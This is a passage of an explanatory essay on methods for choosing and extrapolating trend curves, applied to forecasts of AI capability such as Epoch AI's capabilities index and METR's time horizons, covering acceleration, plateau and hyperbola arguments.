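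New abilities have kept emerging since then. During 2025, the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who expected progress to stop because of the essay would have been badly wrong. But these gains support the strong scaling hypothesis less than they seem to, because developers got much of the improvement from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning at the time of use, neither of which appears in a pretraining loss curve.

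The objection is stronger when applied to prediction. For tasks on which every model is still guessing, Snell and colleagues could predict an ability at most about a fourfold increase in compute before it appeared. If developers quadruple their training compute every year, as in the earlier example, that gives a year's notice, and only to someone who already knows which task to test. Meanwhile, forecasts of the best models have come to rely less on loss. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, the two most accurate methods both started from the release date, which reflects better algorithms as well as more compute but does not explain why the trend should continue.

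## Rules for choosing a curve

When several curves fit the same past data, forecasters can penalize those with more parameters, test each curve on results they kept out of the fit, prefer the simplest, prefer the one whose causes they understand best, or average them. Testing on held-out results has the most evidence behind it. But forecasters cannot use any of these rules to detect a coming change that the data does not yet reflect, and every rule requires judgments that the data cannot settle.

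### Penalizing extra parameters

Adding parameters to a curve never worsens its fit to the past, because the fitting program can always choose values that leave the old curve unchanged. Raw fit therefore favors complicated curves. Two standard corrections are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If the data scatter around the curve in a bell-shaped pattern of constant width, then

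AIC = n × ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of fitted parameters, ln is the natural logarithm, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the curve. Lower values are better.

Suppose a forecaster has results for 14 models and wants to know whether a straight line on a logarithmic scale needs a smooth break, which adds three parameters. Under BIC, the penalty for the break is 3 × ln(14), or about 7.9. The break is worth adding only if it cuts the squared error by about 43%, a factor of e^(7.9/14), or 1.76. Under AIC, the penalty is 6, and a cut of about 35% is enough.

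The penalties differ because AIC and BIC measure different things. AIC estimates how well the fitted curve would predict new data from the same source, after correcting for the noise it has fitted. BIC approximates how probable each curve makes the data, averaged over the possible values of its parameters. A flexible curve could have produced many patterns, so it assigns less probability to the one that occurred.

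With only 14 points, plain AIC is too lenient. The usual remedy, AICc, adds 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1) to it, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of points. The straight line has three parameters and the broken line six, including the width of the scatter, so the required cut in squared error rises to about 67%. A break that halved the squared error would therefore be accepted under AIC and BIC but not under AICc.

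Researchers use these criteria to choose scaling laws. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four forms by AICc, and a broken power law consistently scores best. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) selects the form with the lowest AICc and BIC among candidates with 18 parameters each. Those candidates have equal penalties, so the lowest score goes to the best fit. The ranking changed when the researchers repeated the comparison on random resamples of their data. They warn that their choice is not evidence that the form is uniquely correct.

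The criteria can only compare curves fitted to the same data, so they cannot directly compare a line fitted to data since 2019 with one fitted to data since 2023. They also assume independent errors, but successive models from one developer share methods and data. Fourteen such models contain less information than 14 independent ones, so the penalties are too small.

### Testing a curve on data it has not seen

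Even a correct penalty is designed for new data that resemble the old, but a forecast concerns dates or scales outside the old range. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed how misleading the best fit can be in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, which also proposed the plateau form. They measured an image classifier's error rate as it trained on up to 500 million examples, then fitted power laws with a floor. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly coincided over this range because differences in the floor offset differences in the exponent. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but the curve that best predicted the results between one and two billion examples had an exponent of −0.40. Increasing the data tenfold removes 42% of the error above the floor under the first curve and 60% under the second.

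They therefore proposed judging curves by how well they extrapolate. In most of their tests, they fitted each curve to the lower half of the range and scored it on the upper half. The plateau form beat three simpler forms on more than 70% of 72 image tasks. Its advantage was smaller on language tasks. It was best or tied for best on four of five translation tasks, each with a single held-out point, and it tied with a simpler form on tasks from BIG-Bench.

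Caballero and colleagues then tested their broken power law on the same tasks. It extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the 20 language tasks, while the plateau form did best on 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. But counting the tasks on which each form did best exaggerates the difference between them. Lee and colleagues later compared the average size of the errors, including on curves that neither earlier team had used. The table gives their results as approximate percentages.

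| Form | 72 image curves | 192 language-model curves | 16 double-descent curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10.5% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| Power law with a floor | 8.2% | 5.5% | 11.4% |
| Plateau form | 4.2% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Broken power law | 4.1% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

On the image curves, the broken power law and the plateau form were almost equally accurate. The broken form was usually slightly more accurate, but sometimes much less. On five of the six tasks that paired the Caltech101 image set with one family of networks, even a plain power law did better. On the language-model curves, the broken form was the worst of the four. It was far ahead only on double descent, which the other three cannot describe, so its extra flexibility helped when the data had extra bends.

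Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested formulas on nine datasets by holding out about a tenth of the runs, either those with the most compute or those with the most data. The plateau form, fitted to the amount of data alone, predicted the high-compute runs worse than the Chinchilla formula on seven of the nine datasets, though on one of the seven the difference was tiny. Bryant and Liu's own formula, which keeps the loss between a floor and the loss of an untrained model and has a term for overfitting, predicted best in 16 of the 18 tests. Its errors were typically about a third smaller than those of its best rival. But nearly every team that proposes a formula finds that its own predicts best. These teams choose the datasets and know their own formula best, so comparisons by people with no stake in the ranking deserve more weight.

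A single split also wastes information. With an expanding window, the forecaster instead fits a curve to the first few points, predicts all the later ones, adds the next point to the fit, and repeats. Starting from six of 14 points, this produces 36 forecasts. Eight of them look one step ahead, but only one looks eight steps ahead, so the test is weakest at the long range that matters most. Because the forecasts share data, their errors tend to be correlated, and together they provide much less evidence than 36 independent tests would.

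Testing a curve on held-out points from familiar models can also make it look more reliable than it is. Hu and colleagues found that errors from logistic curves and broken power laws were about four times as large on new model families as on new runs of familiar ones. The larger error is the relevant one for a forecaster who expects developers to change their training methods.

### How many breaks?

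Forecasters can also use held-out points to choose how many breaks a curve should have. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest points available for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeping the number of breaks that best predicts the points set aside. In their later work on several inputs, they then return those points to the data and refit the chosen form. To judge the result fairly, they score it on other points that had no part in the choice.

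This procedure cannot find a break that has not happened yet, because no held-out point lies beyond it. In the researchers' own experiment on four-digit addition, a small network's error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the steep stretch accurately only when the fit included results from at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed points from 415. Someone whose data stopped at 300 would have had no reason to add a break, and any held-out test below 300 would have confirmed the wrong curve.

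The work on several inputs found the same for a puzzle on which networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The formula extrapolated past the breaks only if some of the fitted points were close enough to them. A forecaster can therefore use held-out tests to choose a curve for the range before the next break, but needs other evidence to judge where that break will come.

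### Evidence from 62 technologies

Other technologies have longer records than AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means that for each past year they fitted every formula to the earlier data only and predicted the cost in each later year.

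| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total production so far | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Total production, with a one-year lag | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Date | Close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and total production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Date and total production | Good fit, erratic forecasts |

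The two formulas that combined two causes forecast poorly. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team left it out of the final comparison. The team suspects that the extra parameter in Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula also led to overfitting. These results support the preference for fewer parameters.

The remaining formulas differed little. Forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The choice of curve could still matter a lot for AI, because none of the six formulas has a term for acceleration. The exponential and the hyperbola compared earlier diverge much more than Wright's and Moore's formulas did in this test.

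Hindcasting is also useful for estimating how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's change is an average change plus a random shock. In the simplest version, with independent shocks, the variance of the error after τ years is

v × (τ + τ²/m)

where v is the variance of one year's shock and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the average. The τ comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average change, a mistake that grows every year. With five years of data, the typical error is about 1.1 times a one-year shock after one year and 3.2 times after five. Farmer and Lafond tested their fuller version on 53 technologies and found that, after rescaling, errors for different technologies and horizons followed the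 same distribution. This gives forecasters a way to set an uncertainty range even when their own series is short. But the range describes shocks around a constant average, so it would be too narrow if the average itself changed.

### What counts as simple

The usual argument for a simple curve is that every parameter must be estimated from the same limited data, and extrapolation magnifies the error in each one. But a curve can also have too few parameters. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), omitting the floor from a power law can easily make the estimated exponent less than half its correct value.

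Counting parameters also misses much of what makes a curve extrapolate well. Caballero and colleagues compared their formula for several inputs with three reduced versions. With enough terms, all four can approximate the same range of shapes, but the full formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and eight of nine language tasks. They attribute this to structure they built in, such as a limit on performance when one input is scarce.

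Simplicity also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose an AI service processes 20 documents per dollar one year and 25 the next, which means its price falls from 5 cents to 4 cents per document. One forecaster draws a straight line through the documents per dollar, and another draws one through the cents per document. The table converts both forecasts to documents per dollar.

| Year | Straight line in documents per dollar | Straight line in cents per document |
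|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 4 | 35 | 50 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 |
| 6 | 45 | unlimited, at a price of zero |

Both forecasters chose a straight line with two parameters, and each line is a curve in the other's units. Using logarithms removes this conflict, since a straight line for the logarithm of one quantity is also straight for the logarithm of the other. But using logarithms is itself a choice of variables. *Predictable Scale* (2025) automated this choice by trying combinations of unchanged, logarithmic and power-transformed variables and keeping the one with the smallest error. Such a search adds flexibility that the final formula's parameter count does not include.

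The philosopher Nelson Goodman stated the problem in its most general form using an invented word, "grue." Something is grue if people examine it before some future date and it is green, or if they do not examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support two incompatible predictions about later emeralds. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since for someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen," the definition of "green" mentions one too. In the same way, a forecaster could invent a unit of time that shrinks after 2027 and describe a sudden acceleration as a straight line.

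Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that the two descriptions are on an equal footing only if no other facts bear on the choice, and usually some do. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including color, but nothing comparable is true of grue. Norton argues that no universal rule justifies induction and that each inference depends on facts about its subject. For the document service, those facts include its costs. If most of the price covers chips and electricity, it can't reach zero while they still cost money, so the line in cents per document must fail before it reaches zero. Norton accepts that people know such facts from earlier inductions, so the same question arises about those inductions, though their subjects are better known.

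Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, tries to defend a general measure of simplicity. Anyone can define a symbol that combines all the assumptions of a theory and then state the theory as "this symbol equals zero," so counting assumptions is meaningless without limits on how the theory is stated. Scorzato would count them only when the theory is stated using quantities that people can measure directly, with each measurement giving one unbroken range of uncertainty. Near the critical date, a measurement of color and time that gives one range for green would give two separate ranges for grue. This requirement excludes Goodman's invented words but does not help with the document service, because both of its units meet it. For choices between ordinary units, Norton's appeal to facts about the subject is more useful.

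### Following the causes

One way to apply Norton's advice is to prefer a curve whose causes are known, forecast those causes separately, and read the result off the curve. This approach matters most when a cause stops behaving as it did before.

Wright's and Moore's laws can fit the same past data equally well but give different forecasts. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while total production grows by 20% a year. Cost then follows both Moore's law and Wright's law exactly, with Wright's law giving cost as proportional to production^(−0.58). If production growth then slows to 5% a year, Moore's law still predicts that cost will fall to 35% of its level at the slowdown within ten years, but Wright's law predicts a fall to only 75%. Nagy and colleagues found that total production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all the technologies they studied, which explains why the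 two formulas performed so similarly. The same ambiguity affects AI as long as training compute grows at a steady rate.

*From Sputnik to Starship* applies the method to the cost of space launches. It projects the total payload sent to orbit and converts it into cost with Wright's law. If payload keeps growing at its 2010–2025 average of 13.3% a year, the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. Two other scenarios use the average growth of the past 10 and 30 years. Readers can see what the forecast assumes about future launches and substitute their own view. But the payload forecast is also an extrapolation, and the researchers had to decide how far back to look. They chose 2010 because a statistical test suggested that the relation between payload and cost had changed around then. Payload also partly depends on cost, since cheaper launches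 encourage people to launch more.

A known cause can also be the wrong variable to forecast from. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests of AI agents, the most accurate forecasts started from release date, even though training compute has a clearer causal role. Adding every plausible cause to the formula isn't safe either, as Nordhaus's formula showed.

### Averaging over curves

A forecaster who has no good reason to choose one curve can give each a weight. With BIC, the usual weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2). If two curves' BICs differ by 2, the curve with the lower BIC gets about 73% of the weight and the other gets 27%.

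The result should be a range of outcomes, not only an average. The earlier forecasts for the time horizon in February 2028 were 130 hours if it doubled every 7 months and 575 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months. With equal weights, the average is about 350 hours, or about 270 if the average is taken over logarithms. Neither curve predicts 350 or 270 hours, and someone planning for AI needs to know that both 130 and 575 are plausible.

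Lee and colleagues' neural network, a prior-data fitted network trained on simulated curves, does this averaging automatically. The researchers wrote a program that generated 1.6 million random scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, some have up to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. The program picks the form of each falling stretch at random and adds noise. The researchers hid the end of each curve and trained the network to give a probability distribution for the hidden points. To forecast a real curve, they enter its known points and get a distribution in a single step.

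This works as an average because of how the researchers score the training. The network gets the best average score if it weights the continuations of all the curves that the program might have drawn by how probable each curve is, given the visible points:

P(future | data) = sum over curves of P(future | curve) × P(curve | data)

The network also handles the number of breaks in this way, so it doesn't need a separate held-out step to choose that number. Its average error was 2.8% on the image curves and 2.7% on the 192 language-model curves, compared with 4.1% for the best single form on each. It did worse than the plateau form on translation and ordinary language modeling, probably because those curves were simple and the network allowed for complications they didn't have.

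The team also varied the kinds of curves in the training data, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Curves used for training | Error on image curves | Error on language curves |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law only | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Plateau form only | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Both | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Both, with breaks | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Both, with breaks and rising stretches | 2.8% | 1.9% |

Combining two forms beat either one alone on both sets of curves, which is good evidence for averaging. But adding rising stretches improved the results for images and worsened them for language. Averaging spares the forecaster from picking a single curve, but the forecaster still has to decide which curves to include and what prior probability to give each. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out new breaks after a steady decline, so their average cannot predict one.

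Averaging curves also helps little when their errors are correlated. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's and Moore's laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 2.5%. Curves fitted to the same AI models are likely to have correlated errors too, since a new training method that speeds up progress would make all of them too low.

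## Testing whether progress sped up after 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and several measures of AI capability have risen faster since about then. Forecasters who tested for this speedup found good evidence of it on most of the measures they tried. They have not been able to determine whether progress moved to a new steady pace, is still accelerating, or will soon slow down, and forecasts for 2028 and beyond depend mainly on which of these is true.

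### Eight curves on four measures

The fullest test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fits eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes of Epoch AI's own. One index combines results from several mathematics benchmarks. The other comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. In the table, y is the measure, t is the time in years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are constants to estimate.

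| Curve | Formula for y | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b × t | Constant |
| Split by model type | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | A line with one break, if BIC favors a break | Changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t × (b + c × ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b × t + c × t² | Rises by the same amount every year |
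| Power law | a + b × (t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(c × t) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The analysis uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that it grows double-exponentially.

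The researchers compared the curves using an expanding window of data, which at first ended in January 2024 for the time horizon and in June 2024 for the ECI. They scored each curve mainly by its typical error over the six months after each window. They had chosen six months in advance as a compromise between testing real forecasts and working with a short record. They also prepared the data in four ways, because a period with many releases can look like a period of fast progress. One version kept only record-setting models, and another filled in a value for every day between records. Their broad conclusions were the same in all four.

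They found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Across these three measures, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

The split did not win decisively. To test the ranking, the researchers removed one model at a time (or, in the daily versions, a continuous tenth of the data) and checked whether another curve came out ahead. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best, so with 20 models or fewer, a rival needed to win only once. Several accelerating curves did well enough on each measure that Epoch AI could not pin down a growth rate. A six-month test could hardly have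 separated them, because accelerating curves differ so little in their first year.

The researchers also did not compare acceleration with a gradual plateau, because their list of candidates has no smooth curve that levels off. They separated reasoning models from other models after seeing that the distinction mattered. Their result shows that someone who had already noticed the new kind of model could have forecast well by fitting it separately, but a forecaster in early 2024 had no second group to fit.

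By contrast, a single line predicted WeirdML best, and the researchers found no sign of acceleration. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused on this setting in their recent reinforcement learning, which may be why reasoning models brought no speedup there. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

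The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November 2026 update gives this warning some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at such tasks, but not how fast they are improving at them.

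### A bend in April or a jump in September

Epoch AI has given two accounts of when the ECI began to accelerate, and they seem to disagree. In an analysis of scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record since December 2021. The researchers tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year until that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards.

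The broken line had a lower AIC than a single line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC. Epoch AI converts the AIC difference into odds of 13.5 to 1 for the break. With only 17 points, it is safer to use AICc, the small-sample version, which reduces the difference from 5.2 to about 1.6, or odds of roughly 2 to 1. When the researchers randomly resampled the 17 records, the broken line had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. The break is therefore likely but not certain, and its date is uncertain. The same method applied to METR's time horizon gives a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

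In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models, and even the end of the range for the break, in August, is too early. Something else could have caused the acceleration, but the method itself can also shift the date. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini and o1-preview came out, Epoch AI's reasoning line stood at 137.3 and its non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a jump of nearly five points, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. A method that fits two lines that have to meet can't show a jump, so it can only match the later scores by starting the faster climb sooner. Extended backward, Epoch AI's two lines cross in early February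 2024. A jump in September followed by faster progress would therefore look like a bend early in the year.

The best evidence for a jump comes from the few months when both reasoning and non-reasoning models were setting records. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. GPT-4.5, the last model in the non-reasoning series, scored 137.6 two months later. After that, Epoch AI counts every new model as a reasoning model, so comparing the two groups amounts to comparing earlier models with later ones. The comparison also can't isolate reasoning as the cause. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute at the time of use over the same few months. They may have started some of this before releasing a reasoning model, in which case part of the early bend is real.

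The older paces also differ, at 8 and 6 points a year, mainly because the analyses start at different times. The broken line starts with DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 104 in December 2021, so it includes the large gains up to GPT-4 in March 2023. The non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4. The early scores are also rough, with Gopher's ranging from 82 to 110.

### Two more years on each line

The choice of line matters in practice when the lines are extrapolated. The table extends three lines from the scores in Epoch AI's analysis, the last of which is Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025. The broken line is the published one. The single line is an ordinary least-squares fit to all 17 records, and the reasoning line is the same kind of fit to the eight records set by reasoning models.

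| Curve | Points per year at the end | November 2025 | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10.9 | 151 | 162 | 173 |
| Broken line | 15.5 | 154 | 170 | 185 |
| Reasoning models only | 13.5 | 154 | 167 | 181 |

By November 2027 the single line and the broken line are 12 or 13 points apart, about the gap between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The broken line ends above the reasoning line because it has no jump, so it needs a steeper slope to fit the same rise in scores. If progress had stayed on the non-reasoning line, the best model of November 2027 would score about 153, roughly what Gemini 3 Pro scored two years earlier.

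One year of the two has now passed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The single line was too low by about 12 points, the reasoning line by seven and the broken line by more than four. Even the reasoning line that Epoch AI fitted in September, with nine more months of data, gave 168 for that date, with a 90% range from 164 to 174, so the new score is at the very top of that range. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The result is strong evidence against the single line but much weaker evidence for a further acceleration because, as Bogaart and colleagues point out, it is one data point.

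### Exponential or faster?

For the time horizon, the dispute is over whether growth is exponential or faster. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes to the results behind METR's Time Horizon 1.1. METR fits the trend as a separate step, but Moss used item response theory to estimate it together with the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties. Moss also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

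The four shapes were a straight line on the logarithmic scale (exponential growth), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% ranges. Moss took the 125-year figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a possible threshold for an AI that can take over coding.

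| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the farther one, where their ranges barely overlap. The true ranges are wider, because Moss treated METR's estimates of how long tasks take people as exact.

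The power law allows growth either faster or slower than exponential, and under that form Moss found no support for slower growth. But when Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date, the estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

Moss's result need not conflict with Epoch AI's finding of a clear acceleration, because the two studies mostly cover different periods. Moss's main data begin at about the time of the change, so they can only show whether growth has kept accelerating since then. After a METR researcher pointed out that there were older results going back to GPT-2, Moss added them in an update. The four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the older models produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed closely. Moss did not fit a line with a break, the natural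 choice for a kink, because each fit took a long time to run. Together, the two studies support a change of pace around 2024 but do not establish what shape the curve has taken since.

### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The fit put the inflection point, where growth in minutes per year starts to fall, at 6 June 2025. They claimed only that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not that they had shown progress was leveling off.

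Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is lopsided, as the paper acknowledges, because Ge and colleagues minimized the error in minutes while METR minimizes it in logarithms. A five-minute error hardly matters for a model with a horizon of 162 minutes, but it is about as large as GPT-4's entire horizon. Measuring in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest few models, and a short stretch of any curve looks fairly straight, much like the middle of an S.

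An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Models from around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes in METR's data at the time, which implies a ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR first estimated its horizon at 4.8 hours, but the range of under two hours to 20 hours was too wide to refute the curve. The estimate for Opus 4.6 did refute it, because even the low end of Cotra's range for its horizon, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

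Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which a model's horizon depends on two technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, gains from pretraining were slowing when reasoning arrived and kept the overall trend going. The paper includes a proof that a product of evenly spaced S-curves looks exponential at first, slows as each component levels off, and flattens after the last one. Under this model, exponential growth lasts only as long as developers keep finding new components.

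The fitted version tracked METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened soon afterward, but no such flattening had appeared in the real data by November. Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, and the ECI reached a record well above its earlier trend. The model's dates were wrong, but its reasoning does not depend on them. A long exponential can consist of many S-curves, and forecasters cannot tell from a fit to the total whether another one is coming.

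METR rejects logistic fits for a simpler reason, namely that it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

### The case for a hyperbola

Some forecasters expect the curve to rise to infinity at a fixed date instead of levelling off. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, used such a projection for METR's time horizons. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, argues more carefully for a hyperbola, a curve of this kind, by changing the measure. It uses the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested, instead of the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

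METR's curves for people and for models can both be written as

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

where t is the length of the task and b sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The two curves cross at the length t* for which

log₂(t*) = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

GPT-5, for example, was more reliable than METR's testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, about twice its 50% horizon. The testers did better on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If a model's b falls to the human value, the denominator reaches zero and t* becomes infinite, which means the model is more reliable than the testers at every task length. Exponential growth could not make t* infinite in a finite time.

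The statistics partly fit this argument. The essay uses Akaike weights, which divide a total of 1 among the candidate curves according to their AIC. On the human-relative measure, the hyperbola got 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. On METR's own 50% horizon, the hyperbola got 0.45 and the exponential 0.55. The author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and warns that the weights are sensitive to such choices.

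The fitted hyperbola reached infinity on 2 September 2026. METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to finish long tasks, so the author also tried assuming higher human success rates. The measured human curve implies a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. Raising that rate to 50% moved the date to December 2026, and raising it to 80% moved it to April 2027.

Claude Opus 4.5 showed how unstable the measure is. Its b was 0.40, almost the same as the human value of 0.38, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. With the stronger human baseline of 50%, its horizon was 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The essay's author does not take the huge figure literally but still sees it as support for a hyperbola. It is better evidence that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's testers. Because the measure can change this much with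 the choice of baseline, it is weak evidence about the shape of progress in general, and the author finds no clear case for a hyperbola in METR's usual horizon.

### Whether the faster pace can last

Some people accept that progress sped up but expect the speedup to end. They pointed out early in 2026 that reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training, so developers could multiply it many times over while adding little to total compute. If it starts at 4% of pretraining compute, making it 25 times larger raises the total from 1.04 to 2 times pretraining compute. Another 25-fold increase would raise the total to 26 times pretraining compute, 13 times the previous total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

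The period when reinforcement learning took only a small share of compute may have been short. The share was under 4% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Epoch AI estimates it was about 10% for o3, released in April 2025. For Grok 4, released three months later, its developer xAI presented a chart implying as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, though Epoch AI thinks the true share was lower. The supply of chips limits further growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023.

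On this argument, the time horizon should return to doubling every seven months some time in 2026 or 2027, but it would keep its earlier gains. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven leave the horizon about 11 times longer than it would otherwise have been, or two years ahead of the old schedule. A forecaster who expects the boost to end should therefore extrapolate from today's level at the slower pace, rather than return to the old trend line.

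The expected slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. That is evidence against a return to the old pace in 2026, but not against one in 2027. It also does not prove that reinforcement learning still contributes as much as before, because gains from other sources may have offset a decline. One possible source is AI's own contribution to research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines. The leading companies publish little about how they divide their compute or how much progress each use produces, so this explanation is hard to check.

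## How the measuring scale shapes the curve

Whether AI capabilities grow exponentially, faster or slower depends on the units of the curve's vertical axis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later, has one of 719 minutes. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

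### No natural unit of capability

Nobody has found a unit of AI capability that, like the meter, stays the same size all along the scale. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A model that solves 90% of a math test is probably better at math than one that solves 45%, but not necessarily twice as good.

The ECI's units depend on an assumed S-shaped curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

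Hours seem more solid, but they measure difficulty only indirectly. Psychologists who study test-takers often assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs:

human time = k × e^(difficulty − human ability)

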